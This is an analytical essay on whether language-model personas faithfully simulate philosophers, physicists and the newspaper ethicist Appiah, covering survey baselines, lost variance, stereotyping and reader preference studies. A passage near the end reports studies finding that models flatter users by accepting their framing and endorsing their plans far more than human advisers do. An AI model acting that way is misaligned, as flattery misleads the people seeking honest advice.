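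A declared position should help more in distinguishing one philosopher from another, but the study gives no score for that. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera say they don't expect personas to reproduce individual answers exactly. They do count it in the model's favour that it gave different answers for philosophers who had the same position but different "other attributes". But the survey collected no other attributes for philosophers. If two philosophers declared exactly the same positions, their prompts were presumably identical, and the difference came from randomness in how the model chooses words.

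The worst result for philosophers was on structural realism, which is odd because some of the prompts practically contained the answer. The real philosophers averaged 41.4, so their personas averaged either about 63 or about 20. If the personas averaged about 63, those of structural realists may have agreed far more strongly than real structural realists do, which would be stereotyping, or the other personas may have agreed with a view that real philosophers reject. Separate averages for each declared position would show which happened.

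### Baselines that would settle it

The simplest baseline is to remove the declared positions and run the questionnaire 151 times with only "You are a philosopher of science", then 151 times with no persona. If the philosophers' averages were still about 9 points off, the positions would have contributed nothing to the match. Other researchers already use similar baselines. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares each model's persona answers with its answers to the same prompt without the persona description, and with random guessing. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the prompt without a persona as many times as there are survey participants.

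A stricter test would shuffle the personas, so that each philosopher is compared with a persona that has another philosopher's positions. Shuffling doesn't change the group's average or spread, so researchers have to compare individuals. They can subtract the average human answer to each statement from both the people's and the personas' answers, then correlate what remains. Ahn and colleagues did this in one of their four datasets. The squared correlation was 4.4% with the right personas and never exceeded 0.04% when they reassigned the answers at random. The personas did carry information about individuals, but very little. In all four datasets, predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer was more accurate than using the model.

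Even if the philosopher personas passed the shuffling test, their success might come entirely from the declared positions. They should therefore also be compared with a prediction that uses those positions but no language model, such as the average answer of the other philosophers who declared the same position. Beating that prediction would show that the model captures something about how such philosophers think beyond their declared position. Sperber's *Online Materials for "Physicists’ Views on Scientific Realism"* (2023) makes the full questionnaire data public, including the human answers needed for this comparison.

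### The objection that there is no thinker

*Simulated Coherence, Absent Minds* (2025), an essay responding to the study, accepts that the personas' answers closely match the experts' but objects that they are simulation without thought. The essay argues that the model produces likely words without weighing evidence, living through doubt or revising its opinions, so its answers should not count as philosophical understanding.

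That may be right, but it doesn't bear on fidelity, which depends on whether a persona's answers match a philosopher's. An election forecaster's spreadsheet can predict how a town will vote without having political opinions. Even if the model did think, researchers would still have to check whether the answers matched. The same is true of its reasons, which they can test by changing the facts of a case. The objection matters more to someone who wants to treat a persona as an adviser with convictions of its own.

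The essay's second, briefer argument does concern fidelity. Researchers who put their own classifications into the prompts and then find them in the answers are reasoning in a circle: "The model tells us what we told it to say." This objection applies to the philosophers, whose prompts included their positions, but not to the physicists, whose prompts left out their philosophical views.

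## A panel of 277 philosophers: simulated experts agree too much

In the study of physicists and philosophers of science, the prompts for the philosophers already contained their positions. Shi and Haupt left positions out. They gave each model a philosopher's training and specialities and asked for that philosopher's views on 100 questions, on topics from the nature of time to abortion and capital punishment. Since the answers are multiple choice, the study tests verdicts, the spread of views and the links between views, but not style or reasons.

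### The philosophers and their profiles

The questions come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers completed. To simulate individuals, Shi and Haupt needed people whose answers were public, and they found 277 on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. They used the full survey results as a second check.

The 277 philosophers gave 5,281 answers, about 19 each, so 80.9% of the possible answers are missing. Shi and Haupt attribute the gaps to philosophers skipping questions outside their expertise. But everyone who completed the 2020 survey answered at least 50 questions, so the public profiles probably contain only a selection of their answers, and people may prefer to publish the views they hold most firmly. Each model produced between 10,036 and 19,388 usable answers, many to questions the real philosopher had left blank. Because firm views lie further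 from the middle of the scale, the philosophers could look more divided than their personas even if the personas were accurate. Comparing only the questions that both the philosopher and the persona answered would remove this problem.

Shi and Haupt told the model in each prompt that it was a professional philosopher at a named institution. The prompt included the place and year of the person's doctorate, up to five specialities and up to eight further interests, but none of the philosopher's writing. The model then chose from options such as "Accept: physicalism" or "Lean against: non-physicalism". Shi and Haupt scored rejecting a view as 0, leaning against it as 0.25, agnosticism as 0.5, leaning towards it as 0.75 and accepting it as 1.

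The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B. They also tested a version of Llama they had fine-tuned on philosophers' answers. All the models ran at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the model always chooses the most probable one. The models would therefore give practically the same answers for two philosophers with the same profile.

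| Respondents | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between a profile feature and a position | Variance carried by six components |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |
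| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |

### Too little disagreement

People's answers to a question had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the personas' answers. The standard deviation was about 0.25 for people, which is one step on the five-step scale, and 0.16 to 0.21 for personas.

The models lost variance in different ways. Mistral's personas were agnostic in 53.9% of their answers, and Qwen's leaned towards a view in 54.5%. Claude's personas were unanimous on ten questions.

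The exact figures depend on how Shi and Haupt coded the answers. Many questions have more than two options, and the paper keeps only the option with the most variance. About half of GPT-5.1's answers have no score, even though the software could read every reply. This is probably because a persona who accepts virtue ethics and doesn't mention deontology gets no score for deontology. If so, the people and personas who would reject an option often drop out of the count, which lowers the variance for both groups. On the project's web page, Shi and Haupt instead keep the option with the most responses, which gives a variance of 0.071 for people and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models, a ratio of 1.8 to 3.6. People vary more than personas under either rule, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

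Simulations of the general public can lose much more variation. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared silicon samples produced in two ways with the World Values Survey. The samples kept 24% and 23% of the human standard deviation, while the philosopher personas kept 65% to 83%. On seven questions about ethical norms, both samples of the public were unanimous.

### Specialists who think alike

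Shi and Haupt also measured how strongly each feature of a profile, such as a speciality or the country of a doctorate, correlates with each position. In the full survey, the strongest correlation is 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and believing that questions about what exists have objective answers. The correlation of 0.57 in their own sample is probably due to chance, since a few dozen answers can easily produce a strong correlation somewhere among 9,000 pairs of features and positions.

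GPT-5.1's strongest correlation, 0.93, was between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism and survives for as long as the organism does. The full survey found no significant difference on this view between philosophers of biology and others, but four of the models made their philosophers of biology more likely to hold it, by an average of 43 percentage points. GPT-5.1 also showed a correlation of 0.89 between specialising in logic and accepting logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. In both cases the specialty and the view have similar names, and Shi and Haupt suspect that the models are associating words.

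In other cases the models exaggerated a real difference. The survey asks whether the right theory of practical reason is Aristotelian (which ties rational action to living well), Humean (to desire) or Kantian (to principles that bind any rational agent). Specialists in ancient philosophy favour the Aristotelian theory 26 points more than other philosophers do. All seven models showed the gap, which averaged 68.9 points. In the sample of 277 it was 1.9 points, but fewer than five of these specialists had answered the question, so that figure is very unreliable. The sample's figures for philosophers of biology have the same problem.

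Shi and Haupt count theism as a success. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, 60.8 points more than among other philosophers. GPT-5.1 gets the direction of this link right, but its correlation of 0.88 between the speciality and theism is too strong, since no correlation in the full survey exceeds 0.29. A correlation depends on how common the specialists are as well as on the gap. If 3% of philosophers specialise in religion, a 60.8-point gap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.27. To reach 0.88, GPT-5.1 must have made nearly all of these specialists theists and almost nobody else.

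The models also had more statistically significant correlations, 13% to 18% of those tested. The rate for people was about 5%, which chance alone would produce. Part of this difference comes from the number of answers. Each question has about 53 human answers on average, so a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be significant. GPT-5.1 gave about 136 usable answers per question, so a correlation of 0.17 is enough.

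### Which views go together

Among real philosophers, physicalism correlates with naturalism (0.62) and atheism (0.52). To see whether the personas showed the same patterns, Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once for the philosophers and once for each model, and then correlated the two lists. A model that reproduced every correlation would score 1. Claude scored highest, at 0.16, and the lowest score was 0.04.

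Because of missing answers, even a perfect model could not score 1. On average, at most about 53 philosophers answered both questions in a pair, and only about ten did if people chose independently which questions to answer. With so few people, the standard error of a correlation is between 0.14 and 0.33. If the true correlations are typically about 0.1 from zero, a model that reproduced them all exactly would score only between 0.3 and 0.6. Claude's 0.16 is still low compared with that range, but not as low as it looks compared with 1.

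The last column of the table comes from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of questions on which respondents differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The more closely answers to different questions are related, the more of the variance the first few components account for. The first six account for 22.4% in real philosophers, who disagree in many unrelated ways, and 28% to 34% in the models. A persona's answers to some questions are therefore a better guide to its other answers than a real philosopher's would be.

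The components also differ in content. The first human component combines views on true contradictions, possible worlds and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. Claude's first component is about consciousness and arguments for God. Shi and Haupt infer that the models group questions by topic where people don't. Some of this grouping comes from how the answers were coded. Claude's component includes two rival answers to the question about consciousness and two to the question of which argument for theism is strongest. Anyone who picks one rival answer tends not to pick the other, so the two are correlated whatever else they believe.

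### Where the errors are largest

Shi and Haupt scored verdicts by the root-mean-square difference between the personas' answers and those of the real philosophers. Averaged over the models, this error was smallest in the philosophy of science (0.19) and largest in the philosophy of religion (0.37). It was also fairly high in applied ethics (0.27), the field closest to the work of a moral panel. The individual questions with the largest errors were about choosing immortality (0.49), arguments for theism (0.45) and capitalism versus socialism (0.44).

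Shi and Haupt suggest that models do well where the profession agrees and badly where answers depend on personal conviction. But a method that ignored individual differences and gave every philosopher the group's average answer would show the same pattern, because its error would equal the group's standard deviation, which is larger where people disagree more. Shi and Haupt report the human variance for two questions, which lets us calculate this baseline. The models did worse on both, with an error of 0.45 against the baseline's 0.41 on arguments for theism, and 0.11 against 0.04 on which beings are conscious.

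This kind of score also rewards vague answers. A persona that is agnostic about everything cannot have an error above 0.5, because no answer is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. Llama's error was 0.69 on religion and 0.54 on applied ethics, so its personas would have scored better if they had answered every question agnostically. The statistics textbook section *Imputation is not prediction* makes the general point that the method with the lowest error of this kind is a bad way to fill in missing answers.

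### What a perfect guesser would do

Shi and Haupt conclude that the models collapse real disagreement into an artificial consensus. But some loss of variance is unavoidable when anyone guesses people's views from a few facts about them. Suppose 20 of 100 philosophers specialize in some field, and 60% of the specialists and 35% of the others accept a certain view. A guesser knows these percentages and who the specialists are, but nothing else. The table shows three ways of using that knowledge.

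| Answers | Specialists | Others | Gap | Variance | Correlation between speciality and view | People matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 60% accept | 35% accept | 25 points | 0.24 | 0.20 | – |
| The likelier answer for each person | 100% accept | 0% accept | 100 points | 0.16 | 1 | 64 |
| The probability itself | all 0.60 | all 0.35 | 25 points | 0.01 | 1 | – |
| A random draw at the right odds (on average) | 60% accept | 35% accept | 25 points | 0.24 | 0.20 | about 54 |

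Always guessing the likelier answer matches the most individuals, but it widens a 25-point gap to 100 points, so that speciality completely determines the answer. This happens even though the guesser has no false beliefs about specialists. Drawing answers at random, weighted by their likelihood, reproduces the group's split but matches about ten fewer people. No method can do best at both, because the profile lacks the information that distinguishes one specialist from another.

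The variance among people is the variance between the averages of different profiles plus the average variance among people who share a profile. In the example, these are 0.01 and 0.23. A guesser who answers with the probability keeps only the 0.01, so the guesses always vary less than people's answers do. Guessing the likelier answer always reduces the variance within a profile to zero and usually lowers the total variance, but it can raise the total if it pushes two groups far enough apart.

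Statisticians who fill in missing data have the same problem. In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, van Buuren (2026) ran a simulation that removed half the values of a variable and replaced them with the best predictions from two other variables. When the predictors were weak, the standard deviation fell from 1.04 to 0.82 and the correlation with one of the predictors rose from 0.48 to 0.60. Adding random noise of the right size to the predictions restored both figures but doubled the average squared error. When the predictors were strong, the standard deviation fell only from 1.15 to 1.11. In a silicon sample, all the answers are predictions rather than half of them, and a philosopher's profile is a weak predictor.

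Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, so that a model gives its most likely answer, to separate the models' knowledge from random variation. As a result, a 60% probability of accepting a view can't appear as acceptance by six specialists out of ten. Nearly all the variation among personas comes from their profiles, whereas in the full survey no single feature of a profile accounts for more than about 8% of the variance in any position (0.29 squared). The personas would have to exaggerate what a profile implies to vary as much as real philosophers do, so even a perfect match in variance would be a bad sign.

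### Guessing or stereotyping?

Low variance is therefore weak evidence that the models misunderstand philosophers. The fact that six components explain 28% to 34% of the variance is also weak evidence, since answers that depend on the same few facts tend to be correlated. Mistral's agnostic answers are stronger evidence, because a good guesser would not be agnostic about questions on which most philosophers take a side.

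The exaggerated gaps between specialists and others could be good guesses or stereotypes. The question on practical reason resembles the worked example but has three main options. In the full survey, 38.7% of philosophers accept or lean towards the Aristotelian theory, 30.6% the Humean and 18.9% the Kantian. A 26-point gap implies that support for the Aristotelian theory is somewhere above 60% among specialists in ancient philosophy and in the mid-thirties among the others. It is probably still the most likely choice for a non-specialist, so a guesser who knew only whether each philosopher was a specialist would give it to everybody, and the gap would disappear instead of growing.

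The real profiles include other details, such as an interest in Kant's period, that might justify different guesses for different non-specialists. So researchers can't classify the 68.9-point gap without knowing what probabilities the models assigned. They could find out by prompting each model to estimate how likely a person with a given profile is to accept the view. For specialists in ancient philosophy, an estimate of about 60% would mean that the model has accurate information and temperature zero produced the exaggeration, while an estimate of 95% would mean that the model is stereotyping.

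Good guessing can't explain the result for philosophers of biology. In the full survey, 43.7% of respondents favour the psychological view of personal identity, on which a person survives as long as the right memories and character do, and 19.1% favour the biological view. If philosophers of biology are like other respondents on this question, the best guess for them is the psychological view. The survey could have missed a modest difference, but only a large one would make the biological view the better guess. This is the clearest case of stereotyping in the study, and the same could happen on a moral panel with any label that sounds relevant. For example, a model might give a simulated Catholic bioethicist opinions based on the word "Catholic" that few Catholic bioethicists hold.

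Good guessing is also unlikely to explain the wrong links between views, because it tends to make existing links too strong rather than replace them with others. But guesses based on speciality would miss part of a link if, for example, atheists tend to be physicalists even among people with the same speciality. A perfect guesser working from these profiles would therefore score somewhat below 0.3 to 0.6, the most that the missing answers allow. The models' low scores probably do reflect real mistakes about which views go together, but the study can't show how large those mistakes are.

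### Does randomness bring the missing people back?

If temperature zero causes the loss of variance, raising the temperature might restore it. Shi and Haupt leave that test to future work. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests higher temperatures on two surveys of the American public.

They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They took the distance that only 5% of people exceeded and divided it by the same figure for distances to the nearest other real person. A second sample of real people scores 1, and higher scores mean that some people have no close counterpart in the simulation. The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer separately, at the rates found among real people, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the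 other, so combining independently drawn answers covered the public better than the personas did. A simple statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. The comparison favors these two baselines because they had access to the human answers and the language models did not, but it shows how much a simple method can capture with some real data.

Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed no model's score by more than 0.033. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied, but mainly produced simulated people who resembled nobody in the survey. In the worked example, a random draw restored the variance because the guesser knew the right odds, but a model with the wrong odds will draw the wrong mixture of people. Even with the right odds, drawing each answer separately loses the correlations between answers, so a persona might be a physicalist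 in one answer and believe in immortal souls in the next.

Kumagae and Kaneko reduced this problem by including a persona's earlier answers in the prompt for the next question. Including all the earlier answers, rather than at most three, improved every model's results on both surveys, though none did as well as the statistical model with correlations. Larger models from OpenAI and Google mostly scored better than their smaller counterparts, but their personas also clustered more closely around typical respondents. More capable models may simply be better at guessing the typical answer.

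### Fine-tuning on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama with direct preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of answers. Each pair contained a real philosopher's stance and its opposite, such as "accept" and "reject", and training made the real stance more probable relative to its opposite. The 3,434 pairs came from 226 philosophers in the earlier PhilPapers survey of 2009.

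Fine-tuning brought the model's mixture of strong and weak correlations between views much closer to the human mixture, reducing the measured difference by 60%. But that measure ignores which questions the correlations connect. Fine-tuning raised Llama's score only from 0.06 to 0.08 on the measure that compares the same pairs of questions in people and the model.

After fine-tuning, variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model gave every philosopher the same answer. Answers became more diverse on environmental ethics but much less diverse on abortion. The errors on religion and applied ethics fell by more than half, to 0.32 and 0.25, but the fine-tuned model also gave noticeably more agnostic answers, which reduce the error whether or not the model has learned anything about the person.

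Shi and Haupt offer several possible explanations for the lost variety: the model may have fitted its training data too closely, the data may have been too few, or the method may favour a single "correct" position. The mathematics of the method supports the last of these. Suppose a share p of philosophers accept a view, and the training prompts don't distinguish them from those who reject it. That is plausible here, because the 2009 data had no explicit demographic information. If training continues until the method's objective is fully met, the model's odds of accepting the view become

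new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Shi and Haupt set β to 0.1. If 60% of philosophers accept the view, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. A model that began with even odds would end up accepting the view 98% of the time. If the original model had favoured rejection by three to one for some kind of philosopher, it would now favour acceptance by about 19 to one, and the difference between that kind of philosopher and the rest would be gone. Their training was short, so the actual change was probably smaller, but it pushes in this direction.

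One possible remedy is to set β to 1. By the same formula, a model that started at even odds would then end up accepting the view 60% of the time, as people do. Another is ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the answer each person gave, and predicts best when it reproduces the real proportions. Shi and Haupt avoided this method because it would treat philosophical positions as correct labels, but a 60–40 split among the labels teaches the model that philosophers disagree. Neither change would help at temperature zero, where the model would still give the majority's answer every time.

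### More information about each philosopher

The remaining remedy is a better profile, which leaves less of the disagreement to guesswork. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia (2026) built personas from people's backgrounds and their answers to earlier surveys, then tested them on later answers from the same people. This information brought the personas closer to the overall distribution of answers, but predictions for individuals stayed weak and the personas failed to reproduce how people's answers fit together. They worked best for common patterns of response and worst for rare ones. This is a problem for a moral panel because a model is least likely to supply members with unusual views on its own.

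Philosophers' publications are a better source than survey histories because they contain arguments for the philosophers' views. Someone's papers on free will may state a view that a speciality in the philosophy of action only suggests. They may also give evidence about related questions, such as whether criminals deserve punishment. But a typical philosopher has published nothing on most of the 100 questions, so the model would still have to guess those answers. A study that used the publications could score the questions each philosopher has written about separately from the rest, which would show how much published arguments help a model predict a philosopher's unpublished views.

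## The newspaper ethicist: why readers' preference is not evidence of fidelity

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions every week in The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times Magazine*. He gives a verdict on a real person's problem and explains his reasons, which is closer to what a simulated deliberator has to produce than a philosopher's multiple-choice answers are. Several groups of researchers have compared models' advice with his or other people's. Most of them asked readers which advice was better, and the models did well. But readers' ratings are hardly evidence of whether a model gave the advice Appiah would give.

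### Twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) came closest to simulating Appiah. In autumn 2023 they took 20 dilemmas that the column had published since GPT-4's release that March, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. They had GPT-4 answer the 20 questions after showing it one of his replies, to make its style match his so that readers would judge the advice rather than the prose. Christian Terwiesch told Scientific American in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that GPT-4 had also been trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns and "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah".

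Three panels judged the advice without knowing who had written it. The first had 18 members (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 17 of whom took part. The second was made up of 69 business students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and the third of 100 people recruited online. Some panellists rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

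Panellists rated GPT-4's advice only 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). When they had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The intervals in the table are converted from the study's regression results.

| Panel | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
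| Academics and clergy | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| Business students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Online participants | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| All three | 57% | 50–64% |

The experts' preference was not statistically significant, and it is weak evidence because only 11 of them made these choices. The results are compatible with experts preferring Appiah two times out of three, or GPT-4 three times out of four.

Meincke and colleagues then ran a larger study of trust, with 642 online participants who each saw five of the dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, choosing the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, and picked GPT-4's as more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

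Meincke and colleagues conclude that people distrust AI advice less once they have seen how good it is. They also point out that the question changed along with the information, which weakens the comparison. The first group chose an adviser, while the other two judged which of two texts would be more useful to the person who had written in. Someone can find the AI's text more useful and still want to take their own problem to a human.

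### Other comparisons with human advice

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 questions from ten advice columns, including The Ethicist, and gave them to GPT-4 with no instruction except to respond. About 400 readers each compared one of its answers with the columnist's. They tended to find GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall, but 77% said they would want a human to answer a question of their own.

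GPT-4's answers were about twice as long as the columnists', so Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with answers of matching length, about 143 words on average. Readers still preferred GPT-4's answers. The test statistics imply that about 73% of them thought GPT-4's answer was better, although 85% would still have wanted a human.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with students instead of columnists. Sixty-eight undergraduates explained why ten acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. The researchers paired the best of these explanations with GPT-4's. A sample of 286 American adults, who had not been told that a computer was involved, judged GPT-4's explanations more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, but no more compassionate.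 After learning that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair, they correctly identified which one about 71% of the time.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared Appiah with a later model, GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas and scored GPT-4o's higher than Appiah's on almost every measure, including moral correctness and trustworthiness. Nuance was the only measure without a significant difference. Meincke and colleagues note that some of these columns may have been published before the model's training cutoff, so its training data could have included Appiah's answers.

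A much newer model also gets high ratings in live conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, and the researchers told them truthfully which they would be talking to. People rated the model's advice as better and the model as more trustworthy, both by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large difference. But neither group's donations differed significantly from the other's or from those of people who had received no advice. So high ratings are not even good evidence that advice influenced people's decisions.

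### From good ratings to a good simulation

It is tempting to go further and treat these results as evidence that a model can stand in for somebody like Appiah. Terwiesch told Scientific American that he could ask a model to argue in the style of Appiah, Sam Harris, Mother Teresa or Barack Obama, and so get "ethical advice from multiple perspectives". That is a proposal for a panel of simulated deliberators, and it works only if each persona answers roughly as its original would. An argument from the ratings to that conclusion would have to go something like this:

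1. Readers find the model's advice at least as useful as Appiah's.
2. If readers find it as useful, it is as good.
3. The model produced the advice by answering as Appiah.
4. Advice that is as good as Appiah's, and that the model produced by answering as him, is the advice he would have given.
5. Therefore the model is a faithful simulation of Appiah.

The claim about usefulness is well supported as a claim about averages. But the readers judged only usefulness. Nobody asked them whether Appiah would have given this advice, and most could not have known. The experts in the Dennett quiz at least had to say which answer was Dennett's.

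The averages also hide wide variation between dilemmas. In the larger study by Meincke and colleagues, the regression for the two groups who read the advice implies that, with the sources hidden, between 39% and 69% of readers chose GPT-4 on about two-thirds of dilemmas. Readers clearly preferred GPT-4 on some letters and Appiah on others. A model that wrote what Appiah writes would probably produce a narrower range, although some variation would remain because Appiah's own second attempt at answering a letter might be better or worse than his first.

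Readers' opinions are a disputed measure of quality. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that a crowd worker reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached for good reasons after long thought. This is a serious objection to using readers' opinions to rank advisers, but fidelity doesn't depend on who is right, because a faithful simulation of Appiah would give poor advice if he did.

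The third step is true of very few of these models. Howe and colleagues and Aharoni and colleagues both used GPT-4 in its default voice, and Aharoni and colleagues had no particular person for it to imitate, since their human answers came from a pool of students. Only Meincke and colleagues gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing, and that was a single reply. One reply can show how long his paragraphs are and how he addresses a reader, but not what he thinks about inheritance, infidelity or lying to one's employer. Any information GPT-4 had about his views on those subjects came from its training.

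The fourth step fails even if the earlier steps hold, because most dilemmas have more than one good answer. Suppose a woman discovers that her friend's husband is having an affair. One columnist advises her to tell the friend at once, and another advises her to give the husband a week to confess. Both explain their advice well, and readers rate each answer 5 out of 7, even though neither columnist is a good simulation of the other.

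An even split in forced choices is no better evidence of fidelity. If readers were evenly divided on each of 20 dilemmas and chose the advice they agreed with, an adviser who took the opposite side from Appiah every time would still get 50% of the choices.

People don't mistake preference for fidelity when the advisers are less famous. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a British poll, released in October 2026, of adults who had asked an AI about a personal or relationship problem. More than half found it more helpful than their friends or family. They presumably did not conclude that it had given the advice their friends or family would have given.

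### What a perfect copy would score

Suppose Appiah forgot he had answered a letter and answered it again. Readers might prefer either answer, but over many letters they would have no reason to favour his second attempts. A perfect copy of Appiah would therefore win about half of the forced choices and get the same average rating as he does, but so would many unfaithful advisers. If readers reliably prefer either the model or Appiah, that is a sign that the two differ.

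The online panel's 59.6% therefore counts slightly against GPT-4 as a copy of Appiah, about as much as 40.4% would have. The evidence is not strong, because the unlabelled figure in the larger study was 53.7%, which isn't clearly different from an even split with only 20 dilemmas that vary so much. Readers had a much stronger preference in the length-matched survey by Howe and colleagues, where GPT-4 was not imitating anyone. That is at least suggestive, but those readers saw different questions, and most of the columnists were not philosophers.

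A preference also doesn't show how the two advisers differ. A model could reach all of Appiah's verdicts, for his reasons, and still be preferred because it wrote more warmly. If style explains the high ratings, they are compatible with the kinds of fidelity that matter most on a moral panel.

### Style or substance?

Critics have mostly attributed readers' preference to style. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings in their study mainly to style. Terwiesch accepts a version of this point about his own results, since a persuasive writer can also persuade readers that the advice is good. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, and that this may explain some, but not all, of its advantage. The second survey by Howe and colleagues showed that length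 is not the whole explanation either.

Changing the style while keeping the verdict tests the explanation more directly. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected yes-or-no judgments on 60 scenarios, with a short justification for each, from 30 people and from two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation. The scenarios included personal dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. New readers agreed more with the models than with the people on these dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite one model's answers to be shorter and to contain typing errors. Readers who saw the rewritten answers no longer favoured the model on personal dilemmas.

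The experiment leaves open how much of readers' preference for the newer model was due to its style, because the rewritten answers came from the older of the two models. Readers had shown a statistically significant preference only for the newer model's answers. Garcia and colleagues also found that length, typing errors and the use of "I" mostly affected whether readers thought a person had written an answer, and had little direct relation to whether they agreed with it.

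There is also evidence that models give different advice from human advisers, and that people like the difference. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions, some of them from the columns that Howe and colleagues had used. Across the whole set, the models accepted the questioner's framing of the problem in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. They suggested only ways of coping or thinking about the situation in 53% of answers, compared with 17% for people, and offered emotional reassurance in 76%, compared with 22%. The paper also found that the preference data developers use in training rewards such behaviour.

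A large part of an ethicist's job is telling letter-writers that they have asked the wrong question. A model that accepts the question as asked may therefore please readers by omitting something Appiah would have said. Maier and colleagues saw a similar pattern in conversation, where ChatGPT-5.5 endorsed the other person's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The more an adviser, human or AI, agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was.

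Aharoni and colleagues suspect that style and content can't be fully separated, because readers infer meaning from word choice. "You might consider telling her" and "Tell her" differ in both style and how firm the verdict is. But the ratings aren't evidence of fidelity whether they reflect style or content, since ratings of style don't measure whether the model shares Appiah's verdicts and reasons, and ratings of content would mean that readers preferred content that was not Appiah's.

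### Believing that a machine wrote it

Garcia and colleagues also asked their readers to guess the source of each answer. Readers guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set and 71% for the newer one's. They agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, regardless of the actual source. So the same readers could prefer the newer model's answers to personal dilemmas while attributing most of the answers they liked to people.

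Readers guessed for themselves whether an answer came from AI, so that belief may not have caused their disagreement. Someone who finds an answer repellent may infer that only a machine could have written it. Garcia and colleagues found that readers were more likely to disagree with answers containing words such as "save" and "lives", which often appear in cost-benefit calculations. In the rewritten answers, readers also took such words as a sign of AI.

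The labelled and unlabelled groups in the study by Meincke and colleagues don't have this problem, because the researchers chose at random who saw the labels. Labels lowered the share of participants choosing GPT-4's advice from 53.7% to 46.8%. They also changed a slight, non-significant lead for GPT-4 in the ratings to a significant lead for Appiah of 0.28 points on the seven-point scale.

The advice was identical in both groups, so it matched what Appiah would say to the same degree. Readers' preference still differed by seven percentage points between the groups, so it must measure something besides fidelity. Maier and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI and trusted it more than they trusted people, which suggests that the effect of knowing the source may vary over time or between settings.

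The ratings still have some use. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that Terwiesch used to love The Ethicist but no longer reads it. His experiment gives him some reason to stop if he read the column for useful advice on moral problems, but not if he read it to learn what Appiah thinks.

### A fidelity test on the same columns

The columns could support a proper test without Appiah's cooperation, because his published answers can serve as the answer key. (He did not respond when Scientific American asked him to comment.) Researchers would use letters published after the model's training data ended and make sure the model could not search for his replies. The model would then answer each letter several times under different instructions: with no persona, with only Appiah's name, with one sample column, and with a large library of his columns and books.

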